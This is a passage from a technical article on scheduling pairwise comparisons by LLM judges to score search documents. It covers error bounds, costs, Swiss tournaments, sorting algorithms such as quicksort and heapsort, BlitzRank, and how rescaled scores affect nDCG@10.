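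Even when the comparison graph is connected, its shape affects the error in the scores, as Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Comparing each search result only with the one ranked just below it produces a chain, which gives poor scores because errors add up along it. Suppose an evaluator makes 400 comparisons along a chain of 100 equally good documents, about four per neighbouring pair. The gap between the two ends then has a standard error of about 1,720 Elo points. If the same number of comparisons gives each document eight random opponents, the standard error is about 190 points.

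Similarly, two groups of documents do badly if they are thoroughly compared internally but linked by a single pair, because the whole gap between the groups depends on that pair. A star, in which every document is compared with one reference document, does well in the calculation by Shah and colleagues, but it relies completely on the assumption that the judgements fit on one scale. According to *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017), a connected graph is enough for accurate estimates under models such as Bradley–Terry if the judge can repeat each comparison without limit. If the preferences satisfy only strong stochastic transitivity, a connected graph is not enough when a large group of documents are never compared with each other, as in a star.

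### What the theoretical bounds say

Shah and colleagues proved that for $n$ documents and $N$ comparisons, the total squared error can shrink no faster than in proportion to $n^2/N$. Each document appears in $m=2N/n$ comparisons on average, so the squared error per document is at best proportional to $1/m$, as in the simple formula. Judging all pairs achieves this rate, and so does a sparse graph without bottlenecks, which random pairing usually produces. Shah and colleagues recommend the sparse graph for small comparison budgets.

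The number of comparisons per document is therefore a better guide than the share of all pairs. Liusie and colleagues report that with many candidate texts, using 2% of the comparisons can perform about as well as using all of them. But 2% of the pairs gives each document about 20 comparisons in a set of 1,000 documents and only about two in a set of 100, which is far too few for a useful score.

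*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) scores items by a random walk that tends to move from each item to those that beat it. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends on it. The paper proves that, for $n$ items, the number of random comparisons must grow at least as fast as $n\log n$, because with fewer the comparisons may not connect all the items. Slightly faster growth is enough for accurate scores. The number of comparisons per document therefore has to grow only with $\log n$. Going from 100 documents to 1,000 raises the number per document by half, while the number of possible pairs grows a hundredfold.

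This bound describes growth but can't be used to decide how many comparisons to run. One condition of the theorem requires about $640\ln n$ opponents per document, even with the smallest constant the proof allows. For 100 documents, that comes to 2,947 opponents, but each document has only 99. The condition can't be met with fewer than about 5,500 documents.

In simulations by Negahban and colleagues with 400 items, the errors of both Rank Centrality and a Bradley–Terry fit were almost indistinguishable from the Cramér–Rao bound, a theoretical minimum for unbiased methods. A better fitting method is therefore unlikely to reduce the number of comparisons needed by much. However, each item was compared 32 times with each of about 60 others, which is far more data than a document usually gets.

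An evaluator who only needs to identify the top ten documents can ignore many of the gaps between scores. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) shows that the number of comparisons needed to find the top $k$ items grows with the inverse square of the gap between items $k$ and $k+1$. Under the simple formula, a 95% chance of putting the tenth document ahead of the eleventh takes about 16 comparisons per document if the two are 200 Elo points apart, 65 at 100 points and 261 at 50. Comparing every pair of 100 documents once gives each document 99 comparisons, which is too few to resolve a 50-point gap at the cut-off.

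### When repeating a comparison adds nothing

The standard-error formula assumes that each verdict is an independent draw. A deterministic judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so repeating the call adds no information. But if an evaluator runs the same 20 comparisons four times and counts each repeat as new evidence, the calculated standard error falls from 78 Elo points to 39.

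*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows this with cached answers to 128 problems. The second answer to each problem was a copy of the first, so the two always agreed. The estimated interval for majority-vote accuracy therefore shrank to a single value, but the accuracy measured with more answers differed from that value by up to 0.78 percentage points.

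Repeated pairs can also enter a schedule by accident. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) used 1,717 comparisons to rate 229 acts, about 15 per act. It did not exclude pairs that the model had already judged, so between 16% and 20% of the comparisons were repeats. With a deterministic judge, each act would have had only about 12 informative comparisons.

Most LLM judges' verdicts are neither fully random nor fully repeatable. When Han and Kim had LLMs judge about 500 pairs of chatbot answers three times in both orders, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the same combined verdict all three times on every pair, and GPT-6 Luna did so on 81% of them. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature zero on one cloud platform.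 The rate at which verdicts changed between runs ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Repeating a comparison helps to find a judge's majority verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of good chatbot answers 50 times each, with the answers in random order. At the default temperature, a single verdict matched the model's majority verdict 87% of the time, and reaching 95% took a majority vote of 11 verdicts. Three verdicts were enough for the 14 easier pairs, but 50 were not enough for the 15 harder ones. At temperature zero, 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's still differed from the majority. Yagubyan attributes these differences to the provider's computing systems, but the order of the answers also varied between trials, so some of them may be due to position bias.

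For document scores, it is better to use calls on new, equally close opponents than on repeating the same pairs, because repeated judgements of a pair all share whatever is peculiar about it. Judging 99 different pairs once takes as many calls as judging 9 pairs 11 times.

The same reasoning applies to bootstrap intervals. A bootstrap randomly resamples the existing comparisons with replacement, refits the scores, and repeats this many times. A document's interval is the range that contains, say, 95% of its resulting scores. With a deterministic judge, the interval mainly measures how much the document's score depended on which other documents it was compared with. It can't measure how far the judge differs from people. The evaluator should resample whole pairs, keeping repeats and both orders of a pair together, or the interval will be too narrow.

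A bootstrap also overstates the distance to the all-pairs scores. Once a deterministic judge has compared every pair among 100 documents, the all-pairs scores are known exactly, but the bootstrap would still give a standard error of roughly 35 points. For a document that has faced $m$ of its $n-1$ possible opponents, the evaluator can correct for this by multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt{1-m/(n-1)}$. The correction reduces the standard error from 78 to 69 points with 20 of 99 opponents, and from 49 to 35 with 50. The uncorrected standard error is more suitable for estimating how the document might compare with similar documents outside the set.

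### What the calls cost

Suppose an evaluator needs scores for 1,000 queries with 100 documents each. Each comparison involves two documents, so comparing each document 8 times takes an average of 4 calls per document, as many as grading every document four times. The last column uses the price that Li and colleagues reported for GPT-6 Astra, about $12 per 1,000 judgements. Actual prices depend on document length.

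| Method | Calls, one order | Calls, both orders | Cost, one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, one grade each | 100,000 | – | – |
| 8 comparisons per document | 400,000 | 800,000 | $4,800 |
| 20 comparisons per document | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | $12,000 |
| All pairs | 4,950,000 | 9,900,000 | $59,400 |

Faggioli and colleagues cite a cost of 25 cents per human judgement, so human labels for all 100,000 documents would cost about $25,000. Judging all pairs with an expensive model can therefore cost more than human labels. The judge JEV costs only 4 cents per 1,000 judgements, so judging all pairs with it would cost about $200.

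Using several judges multiplies the number of calls again. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, had five models compare every pair of generated texts in both orders, which takes $5n(n-1)$ calls for $n$ texts. This is manageable for a handful of texts, but the job in the table would take 49.5 million calls. Braun and Forell name this growth in calls as a main limitation. They also tried sorting algorithms, which need far fewer comparisons, but ran into frequent draws and intransitive judgements.

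### Accuracy for a given number of calls

*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, December 2025) used a simulation to measure the trade-off between the number of comparisons and the accuracy of the scores. The paper is about scoring texts by how biased their language is, but the simulation applies to any quality that a judge can compare. It used 1,000 texts with known scores from 1 to 1,000. The simulated judge picked the right text about 80% of the time when the scores were 90 points apart, and its accuracy was capped at 99%. In some runs it also consistently misjudged 50 or 200 of the texts by 200 points.

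| Method | Cost in pairwise calls | Rank correlation with the true scores (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 rounds of pairs | 12,000 | 0.92 |
| 24 rounds, dropping the extremes | 4,759 | 0.89 |
| 3 rounds of lists of ten | 1,500 | 0.93 |

The 24 rounds covered only 2.4% of all possible pairs. In the cheaper pairwise version, the program removed texts from both ends of the ranking after the first eight rounds. This cut the cost by 60% and lowered the correlation by 0.03.

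In the list method, the judge ranked ten texts at once. Each list implied 45 pairwise comparisons but counted as five pairwise calls because its prompt was longer. After three rounds, each text had 27 implied comparisons, slightly more than the 24 in the pairwise schedule, so the similar accuracy is unsurprising. For the same number of comparisons, lists did worse than separate pairs, and their only advantage was a lower price.

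Real data supported this result. On 3,673 news sentences that experts had labelled as biased or not, GPT-5-nano's Bradley–Terry scores gave an F1 of 0.790 with pairs and 0.784 with lists. Neither was clearly better than direct grading with the stronger GPT-5-mini, which scored 0.792. Lists with GPT-5-mini reached 0.808. Because this test used single sentences, it doesn't show whether lists of ten work as well for long search documents.

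In every simulated setting, Bradley–Terry scores were more accurate than Elo ratings from the same comparisons, and pairing texts with similar scores worked better than random pairing. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Bradley–Terry was slightly better than win counts when the judge had compared only some of the pairs.

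The correlation of 0.92 depends on how widely the scores are spread relative to the judge's errors. That spread differs from query to query, so the figure does not predict the correlation for search results.

### When to stop

A fixed number of comparisons will be too many for some queries and too few for others, so an evaluator needs a check on the scores themselves. One option is to split the judged pairs for a query at random into two halves, fit a score to each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation is $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the scores from all the comparisons:

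$$R=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A correlation of 0.70 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.82. To reach a target $R^*$, the evaluator needs about

$$\frac{R^*(1-R)}{R(1-R^*)}$$

times as many comparisons. Going from 0.82 to 0.90 takes 1.9 times as many, so a query with 20 comparisons per document would need about 39.

The target is harder to reach for a query whose documents are all similar. With a standard error of 78 Elo points, the reliability is about 0.87 if the true scores have a standard deviation of 200 points, and about 0.62 if they have a standard deviation of 100. For a query with 100 irrelevant candidates, low reliability may be harmless, because the order of irrelevant documents doesn't matter.

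The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the extra comparisons resemble the existing ones but have independent errors. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) applied it to the agreement between two different judges, which was 0.71 for comparisons and 0.36 for separate scores. The paper estimated that reaching 0.8 would take 1.6 judge calls per candidate for comparisons and about 7 for separate scores. Those figures would apply to extra calls from different judges, since repeated calls to one judge would repeat its peculiarities.

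A more direct rule for comparing search systems is to bootstrap the conclusion. The evaluator resamples the pairs, refits the scores, recalculates each system's nDCG@10, and stops collecting comparisons when the same system is ahead in at least 95% of the samples. The bootstrap should resample the queries too. When Ayyagari resampled both the prompts and repeated runs of the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ranking of ten models were too close to separate. Most of this uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, and little came from variation in the judge's verdicts. Adding queries may therefore help more than adding comparisons per query.

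Two nearly equal systems may never reach 95%, so the rule also needs a maximum number of comparisons. Checking after every round increases the risk of reaching 95% by luck.

A pilot avoids both difficulties. The evaluator judges all pairs for 20 randomly chosen queries, which takes 99,000 calls, about a quarter of the number needed for 8 comparisons per document across the whole job. The evaluator can then replay any schedule from the stored verdicts without further calls. This includes a Swiss tournament, where a simple split into halves is unreliable because later pairs depend on earlier results. The evaluator picks the smallest number of comparisons that gives scores close enough to the all-pairs scores on most of the 20 queries, and uses that number for the remaining queries.

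## Which pairs to compare

For a fixed number of comparisons, a good schedule gives every document enough opponents and uses any extra calls on documents whose order is uncertain and matters most, usually those near the top of the list. Choosing pairs based on earlier verdicts is slower, because the evaluator has to wait for them.

### Six documents, several schedules

Suppose a query has six candidates, A to F, in order from best to worst, and the judge always picks the better of two. Judging all 15 pairs would give the full order, but there are many ways to judge fewer.

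The simplest method is to draw pairs at random. Six documents form 15 pairs. If a program draws 6 of those pairs, there is a 25% chance that at least one document has no opponent and a 27% chance that the comparisons don't link all six documents.

A random cycle avoids both problems. The program shuffles the documents, say into the order C, F, A, D, B, E, then compares each document with the next and the last with the first. These six comparisons always link all the documents and give each one two opponents. A second shuffle adds another cycle, which gives each document up to four opponents, or fewer if the cycles share a pair. Pipitone and colleagues illustrate the method with two cycles of six documents and count 12 comparisons, but one pair appears in both cycles, so there are only 11 distinct pairs and two documents have three opponents.

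In a bipartite design, the program splits the documents into two groups and compares every document in one group with every document in the other. If B and E form one group and the other four documents form the second, this takes eight comparisons. B and E then serve as reference documents with four comparisons each, while the other documents get only two each and are never compared with each other.

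Nearest-rating pairing updates the ratings after each verdict, then compares the two documents whose ratings are now closest. Such close pairs are preferable under the standard-error formula, but the rule doesn't ensure that every document gets a fair share of comparisons. Ratings usually crowd together in the middle of the ranking, so most calls compare documents there, and a document whose rating rises well above the others early may get few further comparisons.

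A Swiss tournament also pairs documents with similar results, but it compares each document at most once per round and never repeats a pair. Three rounds might go as follows, with the winner of each pair listed first.

| Round | Pairs | Wins after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–D, B–E, C–F | A 1, B 1, C 1, D 0, E 0, F 0 |
| 2 | A–C, B–F, D–E | A 2, B 2, C 1, D 1, E 0, F 0 |
| 3 | A–B, C–D, E–F | A 3, B 2, C 2, D 1, E 1, F 0 |

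The best and worst documents are in the right places after nine comparisons. B and C have two wins each and have not been compared with each other. Both lost to A and beat F, but C's other win was against D, while B's was against the weaker E. A Bradley–Terry fit would therefore wrongly put C slightly ahead of B.

A sorting algorithm can also choose the pairs. Quicksort picks one document as a pivot and compares all the others with it. With D as the pivot, five comparisons put A, B and C above it and E and F below. The program then sorts each group in the same way, which takes three more comparisons. An evaluator who only wants the top three can skip sorting the lower group.

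Sorting depends on every verdict being right. If the judge wrongly picks D over A, A goes into the lower group, is never compared with B or C, and is ranked fourth. Sorting also produces an order without scores, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to eight verdicts that never conflict wouldn't give meaningful ones.

| Schedule | Comparisons | Opponents per document | Calls that can run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
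| All pairs | 15 | 5 | all |
| Random pairs | 6 | 0 to 5 | all |
| One random cycle | 6 | 2 | all |
| Bipartite, two references | 8 | 2 or 4 | all |
| Nearest rating | any number | uneven | one |
| Swiss, three rounds | 9 | 3 | one round |
| Quicksort | 8 | 2 to 5 | one stage |

### Random cycles in zELO

Pipitone and colleagues at ZeroEntropy, a company that sells search tools and rerankers, used their zELO method to score 100 documents for each of 112,000 queries. Judging every pair would have taken 554 million comparisons, so they reduced the work in several steps.

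1. **Ensemble verdicts.** For each query, three LLMs compared one random pair of documents. Each model weighed up both documents in writing and then gave a score from −1 to 1, which the team reduced to −1, 0 or 1. The average over the three models became a preference between 0 and 1. The team reversed the document order half the time and adjusted each model's prompt until it used the three answers about equally often.
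2. **Distilled judge.** They trained a smaller model to predict the ensemble's preference for any pair.
3. **Sparse comparisons.** For each query, this model compared 400 pairs from four random cycles, so each document had about eight opponents.
4. **Thurstone fit.** A Thurstone model turned the preferences into scores with an average of zero for each query. Pipitone and colleagues say it fitted better than Bradley–Terry but give no figures.
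5. **Reranker.** They trained two models, with about 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, to predict a document's score from the query and that document alone.

The first step took about 336,000 calls to the three large models. Using them to judge the 400 pairs per query as well would have taken 134 million calls.

The team then used human labels to choose pairs for a second pass. For each query, they checked where the reranker placed the document that people had graded highest. If it was too low, the three LLMs compared it with the document one place above. The verdicts typically favored the human choice strongly. The team added them to the training data and repeated the other steps. This pass therefore depended on human labels, although Pipitone and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the method uses no human annotations.

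To choose which pairs to compare, the team tested random pairs, random cycles, bipartite designs and nearest-rating pairing. They used queries for which every pair had been compared, fitted scores to part of each set of comparisons, and measured the mean squared difference from the all-pairs scores. Random cycles approached the all-pairs scores fastest and gave the most stable results.

Cycles should beat random pairs and bipartite designs because they spread comparisons evenly. In four random cycles through 100 documents, every document gets eight comparisons, and a chain of at most three comparisons links nearly any two documents. About 12 of the 400 comparisons repeat a pair from another cycle, which a program can avoid by reshuffling. With 400 random pairs, documents also average eight opponents, but three or four documents would typically have three or fewer. A bipartite design with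 four reference documents takes 384 comparisons but gives the other 96 documents only four opponents each, because every comparison includes a reference document that already has plenty.

The percentages that Pipitone and colleagues report are wrong. They describe 400 comparisons as 0.4% of the full set, but 100 documents form 4,950 pairs, so the share is about 8%. An evaluator who took 0.4% literally would run about 20 comparisons and leave at least 60 documents without any. They also report that random pairs converged at about 1,200 of 10,000 comparisons, which they give as about 1% instead of 12%. The 10,000 counts each pair twice and includes each document against itself, so if the 1,200 were all distinct pairs, they made up about 24% of the 4,950.

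This experiment measures convergence to the distilled judge's own all-pairs scores, so it provides no evidence of agreement with people. Pipitone and colleagues say that LLM ensembles produce better data on average than the same number of human annotators, but they published no data for this claim, and their company has a commercial interest in it.

The team did publish results for the finished reranker. On six groups of public datasets, the larger model's nDCG@10 was 0.02 to 0.18 higher than that of Cohere's rerank-v3.5, a commercial competitor. This shows that the whole procedure can produce a good reranker, but not how much the comparisons contributed, because the team didn't train the same model on ordinary grades.

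Eight comparisons per document may be enough to train a reranker but too few for a benchmark. A reranker learns from millions of scores, so random errors largely cancel out. In a benchmark, an error in the score of one highly ranked document changes the nDCG@10 for that query.

### Close opponents or an even spread

In the zELO experiment, pairing documents with the nearest ratings worked less well than random cycles. Gienapp and colleagues compared each of the top 50 documents from an earlier ranking with the documents just below it, with random documents, or with documents at regular intervals, such as every eighth one down the list. For the same number of comparisons, comparing neighbours also nearly always gave a lower nDCG@10 than comparing random documents. Regular intervals worked best on the TREC passages, the only collection where the team reports testing them.

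With regular intervals and the best scoring method, 30% of the possible comparisons (counting both orders) gave almost the same nDCG@10 as all of them, while 10% gave a score about 0.04 lower. Across the schedules based on random documents and neighbours, quality fell sharply below 15% to 20%. For 50 documents, this range means 15 to 20 comparisons per document, a more useful guide than the percentage for lists of other lengths. The judge, duoT5, often gave contradictory results when the documents swapped places, so a more consistent judge may need fewer comparisons.

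Other studies support pairing items with similar scores. In Haak and Schaer's simulations, described earlier, this worked better than random pairing. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated 100 items with about 550 comparisons. Swiss pairing with Elo ratings recovered the true values better than random pairing with Bradley–Terry, and a Swiss variant that chose pairs by $p(1-p)$ did better still.

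The second simulation is weak evidence, though. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos didn't fit Bradley–Terry to the Swiss results, so the test mixes the effect of the pairing with that of the scoring method. They also say the variant needs up to 2,500 comparisons on average, so the test may not have been fair to it. Their Bradley–Terry fit needed 20,000 random comparisons to match the win counts from all 4,950 pairs. The two methods should be about equally accurate with the same number of comparisons, so the fitting program may have been faulty.

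The results probably conflict partly because the schedules differ in more than how close the paired documents are. Gienapp's neighbours were documents that an earlier model had ranked close together, and comparing only neighbours links the documents in something like a chain, in which errors add up. A Swiss tournament gives each document the same number of comparisons, which nearest-rating pairing in zELO did not ensure, and the tournament's random first round links distant parts of the list.

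The best choice of pairs may also depend on the form of the verdict. The distilled judge in zELO returned a preference between 0 and 1, which can show roughly how far apart two documents are even when the winner is obvious, so pairing closely matched documents has less of an advantage.

*UNICBE* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested even coverage against uncertainty-driven sampling for ranking chatbots. Each comparison involved two chatbots and one question. Its method, UniCBE, weights every possible comparison and runs the one with the highest weight. The weight halves for each time the two chatbots have already been compared, and for each time either of them has already answered the question. It is higher for pairs whose win rate is still uncertain and for chatbots with few comparisons.

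With GPT-4o as the judge, UniCBE needed about 17% fewer comparisons than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. Sampling by uncertainty alone, as Chatbot Arena does, was slightly better than random sampling with GPT-4o and no better with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Comparing every chatbot with one fixed reference was much worse than random sampling. Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of UniCBE one at a time, and found that losing the rule for even coverage hurt performance most.

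Much of this benefit may not carry over to documents. On a scale where the mean score was 1, a chatbot's score was off by more than 0.25 on average when based on a single question, but by about 0.05 when based on a single opponent. For chatbots, spreading comparisons over many questions therefore matters more than spreading them over many opponents, but a document's score applies to only one query. The poor result for a fixed reference is still a warning against bipartite designs with very few reference documents.

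Random pairs are also statistically useful in schedules that adapt to earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies leaderboards that combine human comparisons with an LLM judge. It shows that if the judge is imperfect, some human comparisons must remain random for reliable conclusions. The better the judge, the fewer random comparisons are needed. An evaluator who plans to check an LLM's scores against human judgements should therefore set aside some random pairs rather than only reusing the close pairs from a Swiss tournament.

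### The Swiss tournament in SABER-Math

SABER-Math is the most detailed test of a Swiss tournament for documents. Of the 150 candidates for each query, Georgiev and colleagues chose 50 by topic alone, 50 by solution summary alone and 50 that matched on both. The candidates that matched on both ranked highest, which suggests that the two signals complement each other.

After the first round, the program sorts the candidates by wins and starts from the bottom. It pairs the lowest candidate with the one closest in wins that it has not yet met, then moves on to the next lowest. It shuffles candidates with equal wins before each round. The win counts affect only the pairing, not the final scores. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard of how well language models write jokes, also separates pairing from scoring, using a temporary rating to choose pairs and Bradley–Terry to compute the final scores.

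Starting from the bottom can leave top documents unpaired. In the six-document example, a fourth round would pair F with D and E with C, leaving out A and B because they have already been compared. B and C, whose order is still wrong, would not be compared until a later round. With 150 candidates, this probably happens rarely, but the documents left out will tend to be near the top, where nDCG@10 is most sensitive. Starting from the top would leave out weaker documents instead.

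A Swiss tournament must finish each round before starting the next, but this hardly slows down a large labelling job. SABER-Math has 1,000 queries with independent tournaments, so the 75,000 calls in each round can run at the same time. The wait matters more for a live search, where a user needs the results for one query.

Georgiev and colleagues chose 20 rounds by comparing the Swiss order with the order from all 11,175 pairs. After 20 rounds, about 700 pairs (6%) were in the opposite order, which gives a Kendall's τ of about 0.87. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. If the errors are spread evenly, each candidate is on the wrong side of about nine others. The total doesn't show how many of these errors involve the top ten.

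*PsychePass* (2026), which rates language models as therapists, reports that four rounds of a Swiss tournament gave rankings highly consistent with those from a full set of comparisons, at about twice the efficiency. With nine competitors, four rounds take half as many comparisons as the full set, so this result is weak evidence about lists of 100 documents.

Georgiev and colleagues also checked the scores against human choices. Two of the authors, both with experience of mathematical olympiads, judged 200 examples, each with a query and two candidates, and could declare a tie. A method got full credit for agreeing with the annotator and half credit if only one of the two judgements was a tie.

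| Method | Agreement | LLM calls per query |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all pairs | 79.0% | 11,175 |
| Bradley–Terry, Swiss tournament | 78.0% | 1,500 |
| Bradley–Terry, random schedule | 75.6% | 1,500 |
| Grading each candidate separately | 75.0% | 150 |

The methods rank in the order one would hope for, but 200 examples are too few to confirm it. The 95% interval for 78.0% runs from about 72% to 83%, which includes all four results. Overlapping intervals alone don't settle whether the methods differ, because all the methods were tested on the same examples and only the examples on which they differ help to tell them apart. The published significance tests compare each method with coin-flipping, not with the other methods.

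The gap between the Swiss and random schedules amounts to about five examples. Even if the schedules differed only on those five, and the Swiss tournament was right on all of them, a sign test would still give a p-value of 0.06. If the schedules differ on 10% of examples, reliably detecting a gap of this size would take about 1,400 examples.

There is better evidence that the Swiss tournament is nearly as good as judging all pairs. The rankings from the two methods differ on only 6% of pairs, so their rates of agreement with people can't differ by much more than six percentage points on a typical sample. The rankings probably disagreed on about 12 of the 200 examples, and the one-point gap would mean that one matched people on about seven of those and the other on about five.

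The Swiss tournament took ten times as many calls as grading and agreed with the annotators on about six more examples. For candidates at least 50 places apart in the final ranking, both methods agreed with the annotators 86.3% of the time. These results are weak support for Georgiev and colleagues' claim that their human evaluation confirms the advantage of comparisons.

The annotators knew the aims of the project, and independent mathematicians might have chosen differently. Only 20 examples had labels from both annotators, who agreed on 75% of them. With so few examples, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 53% to 89%, so it isn't clear how close the judge came to the limit set by human disagreement.

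### When only the top ten matters

The order of the documents in places 60 to 100 makes little difference to nDCG@10, so a comparison schedule can save LLM calls by not working it out. Live search also aims to get the top results right, so the best evidence on such schedules comes from studies of reranking.

Besides quicksort, these studies often use bubblesort and heapsort. Bubblesort compares neighbours from the bottom of the list upwards and swaps them if the lower one is better, so each pass carries the best remaining document to the top. Heapsort first arranges the documents in a tree with the best at the root, then repeatedly removes the root and repairs the tree.

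Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025), in *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, compared how heapsort, quicksort and bubblesort use LLM calls. Heapsort needs the fewest comparisons, but they have to run one after another. In quicksort, all the comparisons with the same pivot can run together. Running 128 comparisons at a time, quicksort was 5.5 times as fast as heapsort and about as accurate. Bubblesort repeats many comparisons in later passes, and storing the earlier verdicts cut its calls by 46%.

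In *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) compared sorting algorithms with a tournament designed to find the top ten documents. The tournament, which Soheil Mohajer and two co-authors published in 2017, concentrates its comparisons on likely contenders, so weak documents drop out early. The team reranked the top 100 BM25 results for the 2019 and 2020 TREC deep learning tracks, using Flan-T5-XL, a small open model, as the judge. The table gives the nDCG@10 for the tournament and for the sorting algorithm that did best at each number of calls.

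| Calls per query | Best sort, both orders | Tournament, both orders | Best sort, one random order | Tournament, one random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.559 | 0.301 | 0.559 | 0.614 |
| 300 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.680 |
| 500 | 0.682 | 0.670 | 0.687 | 0.680 |

The tournament was best with few calls, provided it had enough to finish its opening stage. With 100 calls and each pair judged in both orders, it could compare only 50 pairs, too few to give all 100 documents a proper chance. Sorting caught up as the number of calls rose. Heapsort scored only 0.07 with 100 calls because its tree was incomplete, so it is a poor choice if the program may have to stop early.

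The random-order columns support the earlier advice to judge new pairs before repeating a pair in the opposite order. The tournament reached 0.680 after 250 calls with one random order per pair, but levelled off at 0.670 after 450 calls with both orders.

The tournament's advantage was less clear on other collections. Averaged over seven datasets, the tournament with random order scored 0.568 with 232 calls per query, and bubblesort scored 0.604 with 941. On Touché, a collection of arguments on controversial questions, BM25 alone scored 0.442, bubblesort 0.428 and the tournament 0.272. Bubblesort starts from the search engine's order and tends to preserve it, which helps when that order is good. When the results are used as relevance labels, this would favour the engine that supplied the starting order, so a labelling program should shuffle the documents first.

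Sorting also works less well when the judge is inconsistent. Gienapp and colleagues tested KwikSort, a form of quicksort, on TREC passages with duoT5 as the judge. The list had an nDCG@10 of 0.50 before sorting and 0.42 after. Judging all the pairs raised it to about 0.69, so the judgements were useful but KwikSort relied too much on each one.

To produce labels, an evaluator could combine an even schedule with extra comparisons at the top. With 100 documents, four random cycles take 400 calls and give every document a rough score. Judging all pairs among the best 20 adds at most 190 calls. Each of those 20 then has about 25 opponents, many of them similar in relevance, whereas giving all 100 documents that many opponents would take 1,250 calls. A good document that just misses the top 20 keeps its rough score, so a single wrong verdict does less harm than in quicksort. The studies above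 didn't test this combination, but a pilot that judges all pairs for a few queries would show how well it works.

### Inferring the pairs that nobody judged

A Bradley–Terry fit gives a probability for every unjudged pair. Agrawal and colleagues use a stricter rule in BlitzRank. If the judge preferred C to D and D to E, the program infers that C is better than E without another comparison. It stores the verdicts as a tournament graph, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, and counts a chain of arrows as a preference for the first item over the last.

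In the Swiss example, the nine verdicts also settle A over E, A over F, C over E and D over F in this way. Only B–C and B–D remain open. If the judge prefers B to C, B must also beat D, because C beat D. The tenth comparison therefore completes the order and corrects the mistake the Bradley–Terry fit would have made.

The graph also determines when BlitzRank stops. A document is resolved when the graph shows its relation to every other document, directly or through a chain of comparisons. BlitzRank compares the leading unresolved documents until the current top ten are all resolved. Agrawal and colleagues proved that this always ends with the correct top ten if the judge's verdict on each pair is fixed.

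BlitzRank was tested on 14 datasets, with the LLM ordering ten documents per call. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges, its average nDCG@10 was 0.569 and it used 42,000 tokens per query. Pairwise reranking scored 0.570 with 324,000 tokens. Most of this saving comes from reading ten documents at once. A standard method that also reads documents in lists scored 0.567 with 54,000 tokens, so the graph saved perhaps a quarter of those tokens.

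Longer lists made the judge less consistent. With 20 documents per call, more documents ended up in cycles, and average nDCG@10 fell by 0.004 to 0.009 for the three judges whose results Agrawal and colleagues report separately. With ten documents per call, BlitzRank almost always finished in 12 to 15 rounds, so the number of calls is easier to predict than for a method that might run indefinitely.

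With this approach, one wrong verdict can also affect the ranking of documents that weren't in that comparison. Suppose that in the Swiss example the judge had picked F over C, with the other eight verdicts unchanged. The chain from C through D and E to F would then become a cycle, and the program treats all documents in a cycle as tied. A Bradley–Terry fit would lower C's score and raise F's, but it would still rank D above E. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this risk and argue that it is small with capable models, because the documents in cycles had similar BM25 scores. That evidence is indirect, since they didn't add wrong verdicts to measure their effect on the ranking.

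Inferred preferences are therefore better for choosing the next comparison than for producing scores. If evaluators add them to a Bradley–Terry fit as if the judge had made them, they count the same evidence more than once, and the standard errors are too small.

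## Making scores comparable between queries and usable in metrics

Scores fitted to one query's comparisons show which documents are better than others, but not whether any of them is good. In the example below, two queries have five candidates each, and the judge's verdicts gave both sets the same Bradley–Terry scores, in logits. A linear rescaling then mapped the scores to a range from 0 to 5.

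| Document | Score | Rescaled | Human grade, query 1 | Human grade, query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 3.75 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 1.25 | 2 | 0 |
| E | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Document A gets a 5 for both queries, although it is an excellent answer to the first and irrelevant to the second. More comparisons would not fix this, because the documents for each query are already in the right order.

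### What this does to nDCG@10

Suppose system X ranks the candidates for query 1 from best to worst and those for query 2 from worst to best, and system Y does the opposite.

| Labels | System | Query 1 | Query 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled scores | X | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Rescaled scores | Y | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Human grades | X | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Human grades | Y | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |

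With human grades, query 2 has no nDCG because its ideal DCG is zero. An evaluator would normally drop it, as NIST does with queries that have too few relevant passages. With rescaled scores, query 2 counts as much as query 1, so Y fully offsets its loss on query 1 by putting query 2's irrelevant documents in the right order. Rescaling also understates Y's performance on query 1, because it treats E as worthless even though E is on topic.

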